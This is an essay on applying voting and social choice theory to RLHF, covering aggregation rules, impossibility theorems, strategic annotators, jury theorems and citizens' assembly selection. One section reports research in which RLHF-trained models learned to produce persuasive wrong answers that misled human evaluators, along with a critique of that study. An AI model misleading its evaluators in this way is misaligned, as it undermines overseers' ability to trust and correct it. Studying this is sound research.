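Moore and colleagues also looked for conflicts between the two methods in existing datasets. They found 1,521 conflicts in 98,694 cases (about 1.5 percent) from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of moral dilemmas. The rate was 1 percent in a dataset called NLPositionality and 0.7 percent in Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare. They call these figures ballpark estimates because the number of conflicts depends on how the data is converted into utilities. In their own randomly generated scenarios,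 the methods conflicted 17 percent of the time. At a 1 percent rate, the choice between the two methods would usually make no difference, but it would still affect 10,000 decisions in every million.

### What data would settle the question?

Many feedback datasets can't show how often voting rules disagree, because they record only one label per comparison. MultiPref records four labels, but each comparison is between two responses, which is too few for the voting rules to differ. Measuring how often they disagree would require many people to rank the same three or more responses.

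OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a dataset that could help answer this question. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each one. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues cleaned the data and kept 986 prompts, each with rankings from about 17 people on average. To get a single crowd ranking in a follow-up study, they averaged each response's position, which gives the same order as the Borda count. They acknowledge that other ways of aggregating the data would produce different scores. OpenAI released the dataset, so another researcher could apply Copeland and instant runoff to the original rankings and count how often the winner changes.

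That would be an easy and useful first test, but it would probably overstate how often a different rule would change the result in ordinary use. The prompts were about contentious subjects, and OpenAI generated most of the responses to reflect different opinions. With only seventeen voters, a close vote could also depend on who happened to take part.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. According to the paper, the median annotator completed 26 conversations. That is enough to learn something about an annotator's tastes, but ten people per prompt are too few to measure a close vote.

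For a better dataset, about 100 people would rank at least five responses to each of about 1,000 prompts drawn at random from real conversations. That would produce roughly six times as many rankings as OpenAI collected. Some people should rank the same responses again a week later, to separate settled preferences from mistakes, and everyone should say how much they care about the result. Halpern and colleagues report that the time people take to choose can also indicate how strong their preferences are, and it is easy to record.

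Researchers could then apply each rule to every prompt and count how often the winner changes. They should also draw new random samples of annotators and count how often it changes under the same rule. If changing the annotators affects the result more than changing the rule does, the developer should spend any additional money on recruiting more people. If changing the rule has the larger effect, especially on prompts people say they care a lot about, the choice between rules deserves the attention that Conitzer and colleagues want developers to give it.

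## Do the impossibility theorems defeat the case?

Even where the choice of rule changes the result, a sceptic can doubt that voting theory helps anyone choose a rule. The theory's most famous result is Arrow's proof that no rule for ranking three or more alternatives meets all five of his conditions. If every rule fails at least one of them, the sceptic can fairly ask why any rule should guide alignment.

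### The argument from impossibility

Mishra (2023) takes this doubt furthest in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He assumes that the annotators represent a model's users perfectly, so hiring the wrong people can't be the problem. From Arrow's theorem he concludes that there is no uniquely right voting rule for training a model democratically. Two companies could collect consistent feedback and still produce differently aligned models because they combined it differently. An auditor would struggle to compare the models unless both companies disclosed their rules.

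He also argues, more drastically, that a democratically trained model can't respect every user's private preferences, so "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He therefore recommends that developers build models for narrower groups and tasks.

The second argument relies on a conflict between unanimity and personal rights. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, illustrated it with two men and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise with a chatbot. Suppose a prude and a joker use the same assistant at work, and their employer has to decide whose chats may include crude jokes. The prude would rather put up with the jokes than let the joker enjoy them. The joker most wants the jokes to appear in the prude's chats, to loosen the prude up.

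| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No jokes | Jokes in the prude's chats only | Jokes in the joker's chats only |
| Joker | Jokes in the prude's chats only | Jokes in the joker's chats only | No jokes |

Suppose the prude and the joker each have the final say over their own chats. The prude prefers no jokes to jokes in the prude's chats only, so the latter is ruled out. The joker prefers jokes in the joker's chats only to no jokes, so "no jokes" is ruled out too. The only option left is jokes in the joker's chats only. But both of them would rather have jokes in the prude's chats only, so unanimity rules out this last option. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can guarantee both unanimity and a protected private choice for even two people.

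Mishra's own example doesn't produce the paradox. He imagines two annotators and three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. With the rankings he gives them, the second statement wins without violating unanimity or either person's rights. The contradiction would appear if the second annotator ranked the statements in the order listed. It is also hard to see why a chatbot's public statements about a political party should count as one annotator's private business.

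The theorem is sound, but Mishra overstates it when he writes that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen showed that some combinations of preferences make a conflict unavoidable, and these require people to care about each other's private choices. If the prude and the joker each cared only about their own chats, allowing jokes in the joker's chats alone would suit them both. Preferences about other people's chats could be common in RLHF, though, because annotators usually judge answers to questions someone else asked.

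### A model for each person

In the more recent *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for giving up a shared standard for most purposes. She objects that pooled feedback trains a model for an "average user" who may not exist. She concedes that Arrow's conditions "do not transfer directly" to RLHF, because he studied rankings of separate alternatives and RLHF fits continuous scores. But she draws from his work the lesson that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values.

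She also argues that personalisation has become practical. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text generation, personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15 to 30 percent, and one system can serve thousands of small per-user adjustments from a single graphics processor. Personalisation would suit many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, since the most common causes were the length and format of the answer.

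But Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties the same for all users, whatever they prefer. Somebody then has to decide what counts as harm to a third party, and people disagree about that. She would settle these limits through "transparent deliberation and contestable processes", which again requires a collective decision. Personalisation could greatly reduce the number of questions that need an aggregation rule, but it leaves the hardest ones.

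Personalisation doesn't escape Sen's theorem either. Separate models would give the joker crude jokes and the prude none, although both would prefer the reverse. This puts rights ahead of unanimity, which seems right for jokes. The choice is harder if a user asks how to get into a neighbour's phone, because the neighbour's objection isn't meddling.

### Ways out and what they cost

Arrow ruled out a combination of conditions, so anyone willing to drop one of them can still combine preferences. Developers gain nothing by ignoring his theorem, because standard RLHF already gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, whether or not they intended it. Choosing a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't avoid the problem, because a similar theorem covers that case, as Conitzer and colleagues note.

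Their general advice is to weaken the independence condition. They write that a rule using only rankings must do this to avoid dictators, ruling minorities and people with vetoes. The result can then depend on which other responses are in the pool, but some rules limit this dependence. In one of their examples, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. If the group counts only first choices, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent against 26 for each floor. If it compares the options in pairs, each floor still beats the Indian restaurant by 52 to 48. Both methods violate Arrow's independence condition, but listing the floors separately changes the winning restaurant only when the group counts first choices.

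A developer could instead give up on a complete ranking and place A above B only when everyone agrees. That gives every annotator a veto. If each of 40 annotators has a 5 percent chance of dissenting, they will all agree on only about 13 percent of pairs. According to aashishreddy's student essay *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Korinek and Balwit propose a looser version, in which AI systems follow widely shared values, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where society disagrees. The essay points out that this fallback is subject to Sen's theorem.

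Ratings offer another way out because they can show how strongly people feel. If we add up everyone's ratings, the order of A and B doesn't depend on C. Wojtowicz and colleagues defend adding ratings with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that society's preferences between risky prospects follow the usual rules of expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever all its members are. A weighted sum of individual utilities must then represent society's preferences.

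Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose one annotator rates a short answer 6 and a long one 4, while another rates them 3 and 6. The long answer wins, 10 to 9. If the first annotator expressed the same opinions on a scale twice as wide, as 12 and 8, the short answer would win, 15 to 14. We can't tell from the ratings which scale is right.

Restricting the preferences that people may have also works. Condorcet's cycle among short, medium and long answers requires someone who likes long answers best and medium ones least. If everyone prefers lengths closer to their ideal, that person must rank medium second, and medium then beats both other lengths by two votes to one. But some people want either a full explanation or a single line. A developer can't change their minds, so the guarantee holds only if there are few of them or the developer ignores them.

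Finally, a developer could copy the ranking of an annotator picked at random. This satisfies unanimity and independence, and no annotator is a dictator before the draw. But if 2 percent of annotators think a chatbot should explain how to make a nerve agent, the chatbot would do so for one such request in 50. Maximal lotteries avoid this danger, since they randomise only when majorities form a cycle or tie.

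### Do known trade-offs help anyone choose?

Arrow's theorem alone shows only that a developer must give something up. The more detailed results are more useful, because a developer can judge how much each drawback matters in its own circumstances. A company that samples many paraphrases of the same answer has good reason to avoid the Borda count, and therefore standard reward learning. One that collects a single comparison from each annotator can't measure how strongly people feel. A developer might reasonably use a lottery to choose the style of a poem, but not to decide whether to help with a weapon.

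This usually leaves more than one candidate rule. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries both choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and both handle exact copies of an option. In a majority cycle, ranked pairs is predictable, while a maximal lottery picks at random among several answers. Theorists can describe that difference precisely, but they can't prove that predictability matters more. The claim that social choice offers "known trade-offs" is therefore true and useful, but the theory doesn't determine which rule to use. Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. His proposal supports this modest version of the claim, because publishing the rule helps only readers who know how the rules differ.

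### When annotators have a reason to lie

Arrow assumed that people report their rankings truthfully. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about voters who might misreport them. Suppose a rule always picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three alternatives can win. Then either one person dictates the result or the rule is not strategyproof, which means that someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

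The two theorems are closely connected. Given a strategyproof rule, we can build a collective ranking by moving two options to the top of everyone's list, seeing which one the rule picks, and repeating this for every pair. The resulting ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

The median rating avoids the impossibility result because it relies on limits on what people want. In the earlier example, the dissenter could lower the average, but not the median, by reporting 0 instead of 3. Someone whose ideal lies below the median can move the median only by reporting a number above it, which pushes it further from their ideal.

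As Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge, taking the median discourages exaggeration only if each evaluator wants the group's rating to be close to their own. An evaluator may care more about which response the model learns to give, and when many responses compete, they can sometimes get the one they prefer by exaggerating. Suppose someone thinks X deserves 6 and Y deserves 5, while two others give X a 4 and a 9 and both give Y a 7. The honest medians are 6 for X and 7 for Y, so training favours Y. If the first evaluator claims that X deserves 8, X's median rises to 8 and training favours X.

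### What strategyproof training costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what this means for RLHF. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that each annotator has private weights on the features of a response, but they also allow annotators to label comparisons according to false weights to steer the final model. They show that two existing methods for diverse feedback can be manipulated. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the result of one method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one.

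Preventing all manipulation also severely limits the welfare a method can guarantee. With $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof method must either always follow one annotator, the dictator, or choose from a fixed pair of responses, which might both be worthless. Suppose there are 40 annotators and the dictator values A at 1 and B at slightly less, while the other 39 value B at 1 and A at 0. The dictator's choice gives an average of 1/40, while B would have given almost 1.

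Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the model that does best under cautious assumptions about estimation error. An annotator can still gain a little by lying, but four times as many comparisons halve the limit on that gain. If everyone is honest, the loss in average welfare is at most roughly

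$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each annotator. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more annotators join. The second term grows with the number of annotators. To keep it constant, a developer who doubles the workforce has to collect four times as many comparisons from each person, or eight times as many in total. This is an upper limit, and the real loss may be smaller.

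The guarantee requires a model that can adjust each feature without affecting the others, but a chatbot can't add warnings to an answer without making it longer. The median also ignores how strongly an annotator sincerely feels. If two annotators give caution a weight of 1 and a third gives it 10, the median is 1, whether the third is exaggerating or has the most to lose from a careless answer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found an approach that gives up less, for systems that choose between two responses at a time. Their method holds a separate vote on each choice and counts only which side people take, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. In their model, standard RLHF is also strategyproof if people always choose the response they prefer and training covers the same comparisons that the system will face in use. The earlier colour example differs because the system had to pick one of three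 colours. Blue's supporters could win by pretending to prefer green to red, since a false report about one pair could help in another.

They also studied how much is lost by copying a random annotator, which is strategyproof as well. In theory the loss has no limit, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a few people who care enormously. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers, the loss was limited. People in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed about what was better and differed in how much they cared.

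Payments could instead give annotators a reason to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that draw out truthful opinions even when nobody can check them against a right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A badly designed scheme could also backfire, since paying annotators for agreeing with each other gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. OpenAI may have created a similar incentive by selecting contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers.

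### Do annotators actually misreport?

To lie effectively, an annotator would have to know roughly how others will vote and how the developer combines the votes, and most contractors know neither. Conitzer and colleagues accept that this ignorance reduces the temptation to lie, but they compare relying on it to keeping a computer safe by hiding how it works. Public consultations are more vulnerable to lying than paid labelling, because a fair consultation has to publish its rule for combining votes and tends to attract people who care about the result.

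There is good evidence that people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They told some players that their choices would train an AI. Those players held out for fairer splits even when it cost them money, and kept doing so after the training ended. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants. The players were trying to influence the AI, but they may have been showing it what they really thought was fair.

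In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), a laboratory experiment, participants behaved differently depending on what researchers told them about the recommendation algorithm and whether they expected personalised suggestions. In a survey afterwards, some said they try to help the algorithm on their own music platforms, and others said they hide information from it. The participants had a direct interest in the result, which a contractor labelling chatbot answers usually lacks. Neither experiment shows annotators lying to outvote each other.

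Careless or unstable answers may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from their data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A strategyproof rule doesn't solve this problem, because it removes a motive for lying that these annotators didn't have. Filtering them out is also risky, since they may have different values from the annotators who remain.

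A developer could measure strategic feedback directly by randomly splitting annotators who will later use the model into three groups and having them all rate the same responses. The developer would tell one group that it will average their ratings, another that it will take the median, and the third nothing. All three groups would see how other people had rated the responses. If only the averaging group gives more extreme scores, annotators are exaggerating to influence the result, and switching to the median would be an easy way to discourage it.

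## Does voting make feedback more accurate?

Honest annotators still get facts wrong, and a vote can cancel out some of their mistakes. This is why Conitzer and colleagues expect feedback from many different people to be more accurate on "questions of truthfulness". Condorcet published the mathematics behind this in 1785, in the same book as his voting paradox.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose three people judge whether a chatbot's answer is true, and each is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

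$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the judges are independent and all have the same chance of being right, above one half, then adding judges makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent. For example, if each judge is right 60 percent of the time, the majority among 101 judges is right about 98 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to repeated tosses of a coin that favours the truth. If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less reliable. When each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time with three judges and about 2 percent of the time with 101.

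Similar results hold for choices among several responses. If each annotator in a large enough group is more likely to pick the correct response than any particular wrong one, the response with the most votes will almost certainly be correct, even if it gets less than half the votes. Marcus Pivato, whose 2017 paper Conitzer and colleagues cite, proved results of this kind that apply to several voting rules at once.

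That generality makes the theorem less useful for choosing a rule. It also doesn't clearly favour voting over standard RLHF. Both the jury theorem and RLHF assume that there is one right answer and that disagreement is error, which is correct for questions of fact. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons also already pools many people's judgments. The theorem supports hiring more annotators and choosing them well, but a developer could do both without changing how it combines their answers.

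### Mistakes that people share

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Annotators who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading article or learned the same shortcut, so a secret ballot doesn't make their errors independent.

Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the rest, where a plausible falsehood misleads people. Each judge's average accuracy is still 60 percent. A majority vote of three judges gets 64.2 percent of the questions right, slightly fewer than before, but a vote of 101 gets 75 percent instead of 98, and a million judges would do no better. On the misleading questions, adding judges makes the vote less accurate. One judge is right 30 percent of the time, a majority of three 21.6 percent, and a majority of 101 almost never.

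The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2013 theorem that covers this situation. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence and circumstances lead individual judges towards the truth, plus half the share in which they lead judges neither towards the truth nor away from it.

Diversity helps when it makes people's mistakes less alike. Suppose three annotators are each right on two thirds of the questions. If they all get the same third wrong, the majority does no better than any one of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 74 percent of the time. If each gets a different third wrong, the majority is always right, because the other two outvote every mistake. But recruiting annotators of different ages or nationalities won't improve accuracy if they still make the same mistakes.

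### Giving better judges more weight

Even when judges are independent, an equal vote is often not the most accurate way to combine their answers. Suppose that "true" and "false" seem equally likely beforehand, and that judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ in either case. A vote of "true" from that judge multiplies the odds that the answer is true by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule adds up the votes with weights

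$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush analysed this kind of rule in 1982. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets zero. A judge who is right 40 percent of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

A doctor who is 90 percent accurate therefore outweighs five unanimous laypeople who are each 60 percent accurate, but not six. If the doctor and four laypeople have equal votes, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time. For this group, the weighted rule always follows the doctor, so it is right 90 percent of the time.

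Weighting votes this way violates anonymity, the principle that all voters are treated equally. Conitzer and colleagues are open to giving experienced annotators more weight, and they add that the votes of annotators who influence one another shouldn't count as fully separate. Equal votes may still be fairer, but fairness is a separate argument from accuracy.

Setting the weights also requires knowing how accurate each person is. A developer can test annotators on questions with known answers, but a short test is unreliable. About a quarter of annotators with a true accuracy of 60 percent would get no more than half the answers right on a 20-question test, and the formula would then ignore their votes or reverse them. Scoring annotators by how often they agree with one another is cheaper, but if most of them share a mistake, anyone who notices it will get a lower score and their votes will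 count for less.

### What annotators miss

An AI is harder to judge than most other sources, because training rewards the answers that annotators approve of. Annotators may approve of an answer because it is right or because its mistakes are hard to see, so training could make misleading answers more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with paid evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Thirty-five people saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions. For the question-answering task, the researchers trained one reward model on judgments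 of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences.

| Task | One evaluator, before RLHF | One evaluator, after RLHF | Majority of three, before | Majority of three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 57.1% | 41.5% | 60.6% | 37.4% |
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% | 63.6% | 52.7% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 54.3% | 76.7% | 56.4% |

Wen and colleagues measured individual accuracy. The last two columns apply Condorcet's formula to their results, assuming that judges are independent and questions are equally difficult. In the first row, RLHF lowers individual accuracy below one half, so majority voting, which would have improved accuracy before training, reduces it afterwards. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators became less accurate, depending on the task and reward model, so the decline can't be due to just a few gullible people.

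The programming results also suggest that evaluators made many of the same mistakes. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If the truth were all they had in common, their verdicts would have a correlation of only about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. One likely reason is that they often checked programs in the same way, by writing a few simple tests. Most people who check this way will judge a program correct if it passes easy tests but fails hard ones, so adding more of them to the vote won't fix the mistake.

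The training in this study had serious flaws, however. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports an inspection of the study's code. The reward models for the question-answering task weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check it. The language model was given so little of the passage that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems. With a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes, RLHF raised question-answering accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. The researchers made these corrections for only one of the two question-answering reward models and didn't repeat the human study.

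Their critique is a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as Wen and colleagues reported. But it doesn't change how the evaluators responded to persuasive wrong answers. After RLHF, they accepted 65 to 70 percent of the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these figures how often people miss the mistakes of much stronger ones.

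Other researchers have observed habits that could produce shared errors. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that fluent, well-organised answers made evaluators more willing to fill in gaps and explain away contradictions, and that evaluators often skimmed or looked for keywords. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. If most annotators have these habits, a reward model will learn to favour confident, polished answers, and collecting more labels will only make it learn that preference more precisely.

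Asking annotators how sure they are may not solve this. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) offers a jury theorem for agents whose confidence is calibrated, meaning they are right about 70 percent of the time when they are 70 percent sure. In the question-answering task, however, evaluators more often accepted wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF. Those confidence ratings are only a rough guide, because the payments discouraged evaluators from admitting they were unsure.

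### More people, more time or better objections?

Some developers have relied on collecting more feedback to make up for light quality control. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes a 2022 Anthropic project that did not filter annotators by how often they agreed. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking. They also ran a chat channel where annotators could discuss hard cases, which may have improved their answers but made them less independent.

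Giving each person more time may improve accuracy more than adding people. The passages in the question-answering experiment averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. For fifteen minutes of paid work, a developer could hire one person to read the whole passage or five people to skim it for three minutes each. If the five judge independently and each is right 41.5 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 34 percent of the time. The benchmark's answer key combined the judgments of three to five people who had no time limit.

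Majority voting can also waste the main advantage of a varied group. Suppose a program has a bug, and each of five reviewers independently has a 30 percent chance of finding it. At least one reviewer finds it 83 percent of the time, but a majority finds it only 16 percent of the time, so a developer who follows the majority will usually dismiss a bug that someone found.

Conitzer and colleagues are right that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important, but in this case the developer should let one reviewer block the program by demonstrating the bug. This rule works for bugs and invented quotations because other people can check the objection. When nobody can check it, one mistaken reviewer could block a good answer. Discussion can also spread what one person has noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that discussion usually improves people's judgments, although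 it can also spread misleading evidence.

A developer could measure how much pooling judgments improves accuracy by asking 25 people to judge the same few hundred answers, including persuasive false ones, and then comparing juries of different sizes drawn from the group. If accuracy stops rising after five people, shared mistakes are probably the reason. The developer could also form some juries from people with different backgrounds and others from people told to check answers in different ways, to see which kind of variety helps more.

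### Questions without an agreed right answer

The jury theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The assumption is safe when people vote on the correct dose of a medicine. To apply the theorem to whether a chatbot should joke about religion, we would have to assume that there is a correct moral verdict and that people are more likely than not to reach it. The verdict could come from a standard that society has already constructed, so the theorem doesn't require moral truths that exist independently of people. But if most voters share a prejudice, adding more voters makes the majority more likely to reproduce it.

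A version of the theorem applies to people who vote on their own interests. If each person is more often right than wrong about which option is better for them, and some further conditions hold, a majority vote tends to find what is better for most of them. The vote doesn't take account of how much each person gains or loses. This version also fits RLHF poorly, because annotators usually judge answers to someone else's question.

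Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes. If 60 percent of a community finds a joke offensive, a larger sample makes "offensive" more certain to win the vote, but knowing that 40 percent disagree is more useful. Coyne therefore accepts a yes-or-no verdict on factual questions but recommends keeping the percentages on questions about community standards.

Annotators also need to know which question they are answering. If they are asked only whether an answer is "harmful", one person may report what they think will happen, another what their neighbours would say, and a third what they think the company wants. Their majority verdict combines answers to three different questions. Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and choosing suitable annotators for each. For an answer about a medicine, pharmacists could check the dose while a representative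 sample of the public judges how blunt the warning should be.

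## Whose feedback should count, and how much?

Before a developer can survey a representative sample of the public, someone has to decide who counts as the public. Voting rules take the list of voters as given, and none of Arrow's conditions concerns who is on it. Baum called the question of who should be on the list the problem of standing.

Conitzer and colleagues would ideally take into account the preferences of everyone the AI system will affect. They add that other people may have to speak for small children and animals. They don't explain how to decide who is affected. A school's homework assistant affects its pupils most, but parents, teachers and taxpayers also have a stake, and the result could depend on which of these groups vote. Holding a vote on whom to include wouldn't settle this, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on that.

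If there are too many people to ask, the developer could survey a sample of them, which is the option closest to what developers already do. The public could also elect representatives under a proportional system, in which a group with 30 percent of the votes gets about 30 percent of the seats. Or people could delegate their votes to someone they trust, who could pass them on again. This is called liquid democracy. It lets people rely on those who know more, but a few popular delegates could end up with most of the votes.

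### How many people does a developer need to ask?

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats feedback as a random sample of pairs, each made up of a person and an issue. Suppose every issue has two options, and we judge a model by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. For every model the developer might choose, the agreement rate in the sample will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of pairs is at least

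$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,V\left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $V$ measures how flexible the range of possible models is. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many pairs. A more flexible range of models also requires more pairs, because it can more easily fit the quirks of the sample.

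This partly justifies collecting one label per comparison, since the theorem doesn't require two people to judge the same issue. But it assumes that the developer draws people at random from the whole population. If the developer recruits the wrong people, more labels only show more precisely what those people want.

### Choosing a citizens' assembly

Conitzer and colleagues suggest learning from citizens' assemblies, panels of randomly selected people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Two assemblies commissioned by Ireland's legislature led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

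Most people decline invitations to join a citizens' assembly, so organisers can't simply draw its members at random from the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The organisers invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2 to 5 percent respond. Some groups, such as university graduates, tend to be overrepresented among these volunteers. The organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and an algorithm picks volunteers who together meet every quota.

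Many panels may meet the quotas, and the way the algorithm chooses among them determines each volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose 13 people volunteer for a panel of two, which must include one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate:

| Volunteers | Number | Chance each, if a coin picks the type of panel | Chance each, if the smallest chance is as large as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
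| Women, graduates | 8 | 6.25% | 10% |
| Women, non-graduates | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| Men, graduates | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| Men, non-graduates | 1 | 50% | 80% |

Every panel must pair either a female graduate with the male non-graduate or a female non-graduate with a male graduate. Choosing the first type 80 percent of the time gives everyone at least a 10 percent chance of being selected, and no lottery can achieve a higher minimum.

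Flanigan and colleagues developed LEXIMIN, an algorithm that does this for real panels. It makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Listing every valid panel would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats these steps until no other panel would help. The organisers draw the final panel from this lottery.

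Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older algorithm that fills seats one at a time, using data from ten real panels. Four of them show the range of results:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
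| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEGACY almost never chose people who belonged to several overrepresented groups. Even if such people are more likely to volunteer, that could not make up for their lower chance of being chosen afterwards. On a typical panel, they would have to volunteer about 100 times as often as the average citizen, which is impossible when 2 to 5 percent of people respond.

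By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation alone had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels, and organisations in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had adopted it too. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and drew the winning number live with lottery machines. Each volunteer could count how many of the 1,000 panels included them. LEXIMIN's use is some of the best evidence that researchers can turn ideas about fair collective decisions into tools people use. This evidence shows that the selection became fairer, but not that the assemblies made better decisions.

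De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that LEXIMIN chooses from only a small number of panels, so some people may always appear together. They tested several algorithms on data from 86 real lotteries, leaving out one set of quotas at a time. In many cases, none of the panels LEXIMIN could have chosen met the omitted quotas. Their alternative gives every valid panel the same chance of being chosen. It produces more varied panels, but the least likely person's chance of selection averaged 3.4 percent, compared with 8 percent under LEXIMIN.

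### What would change for paid annotators?

Lying about oneself is a greater danger when a place on the panel is a paid job. In the example with 13 volunteers, a male graduate who claimed not to be a graduate would raise his chance from 10 to 40 percent. The gain can be greater in a larger pool, and *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) warns that a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can raise their chance to as much as 100 percent. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, their method limits such gains as far as possible. A developer would also need to check what annotators report about themselves, which is easy for age but hard for political views.

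A developer who recruits through an online labour platform does not invite people at random. The platform's workers have already chosen this kind of work, and quotas can correct only for the traits the developer thought to measure. Sending letters to random addresses would reach a wider group, but at a 2 percent response rate, getting 1,000 volunteers would take 50,000 letters.

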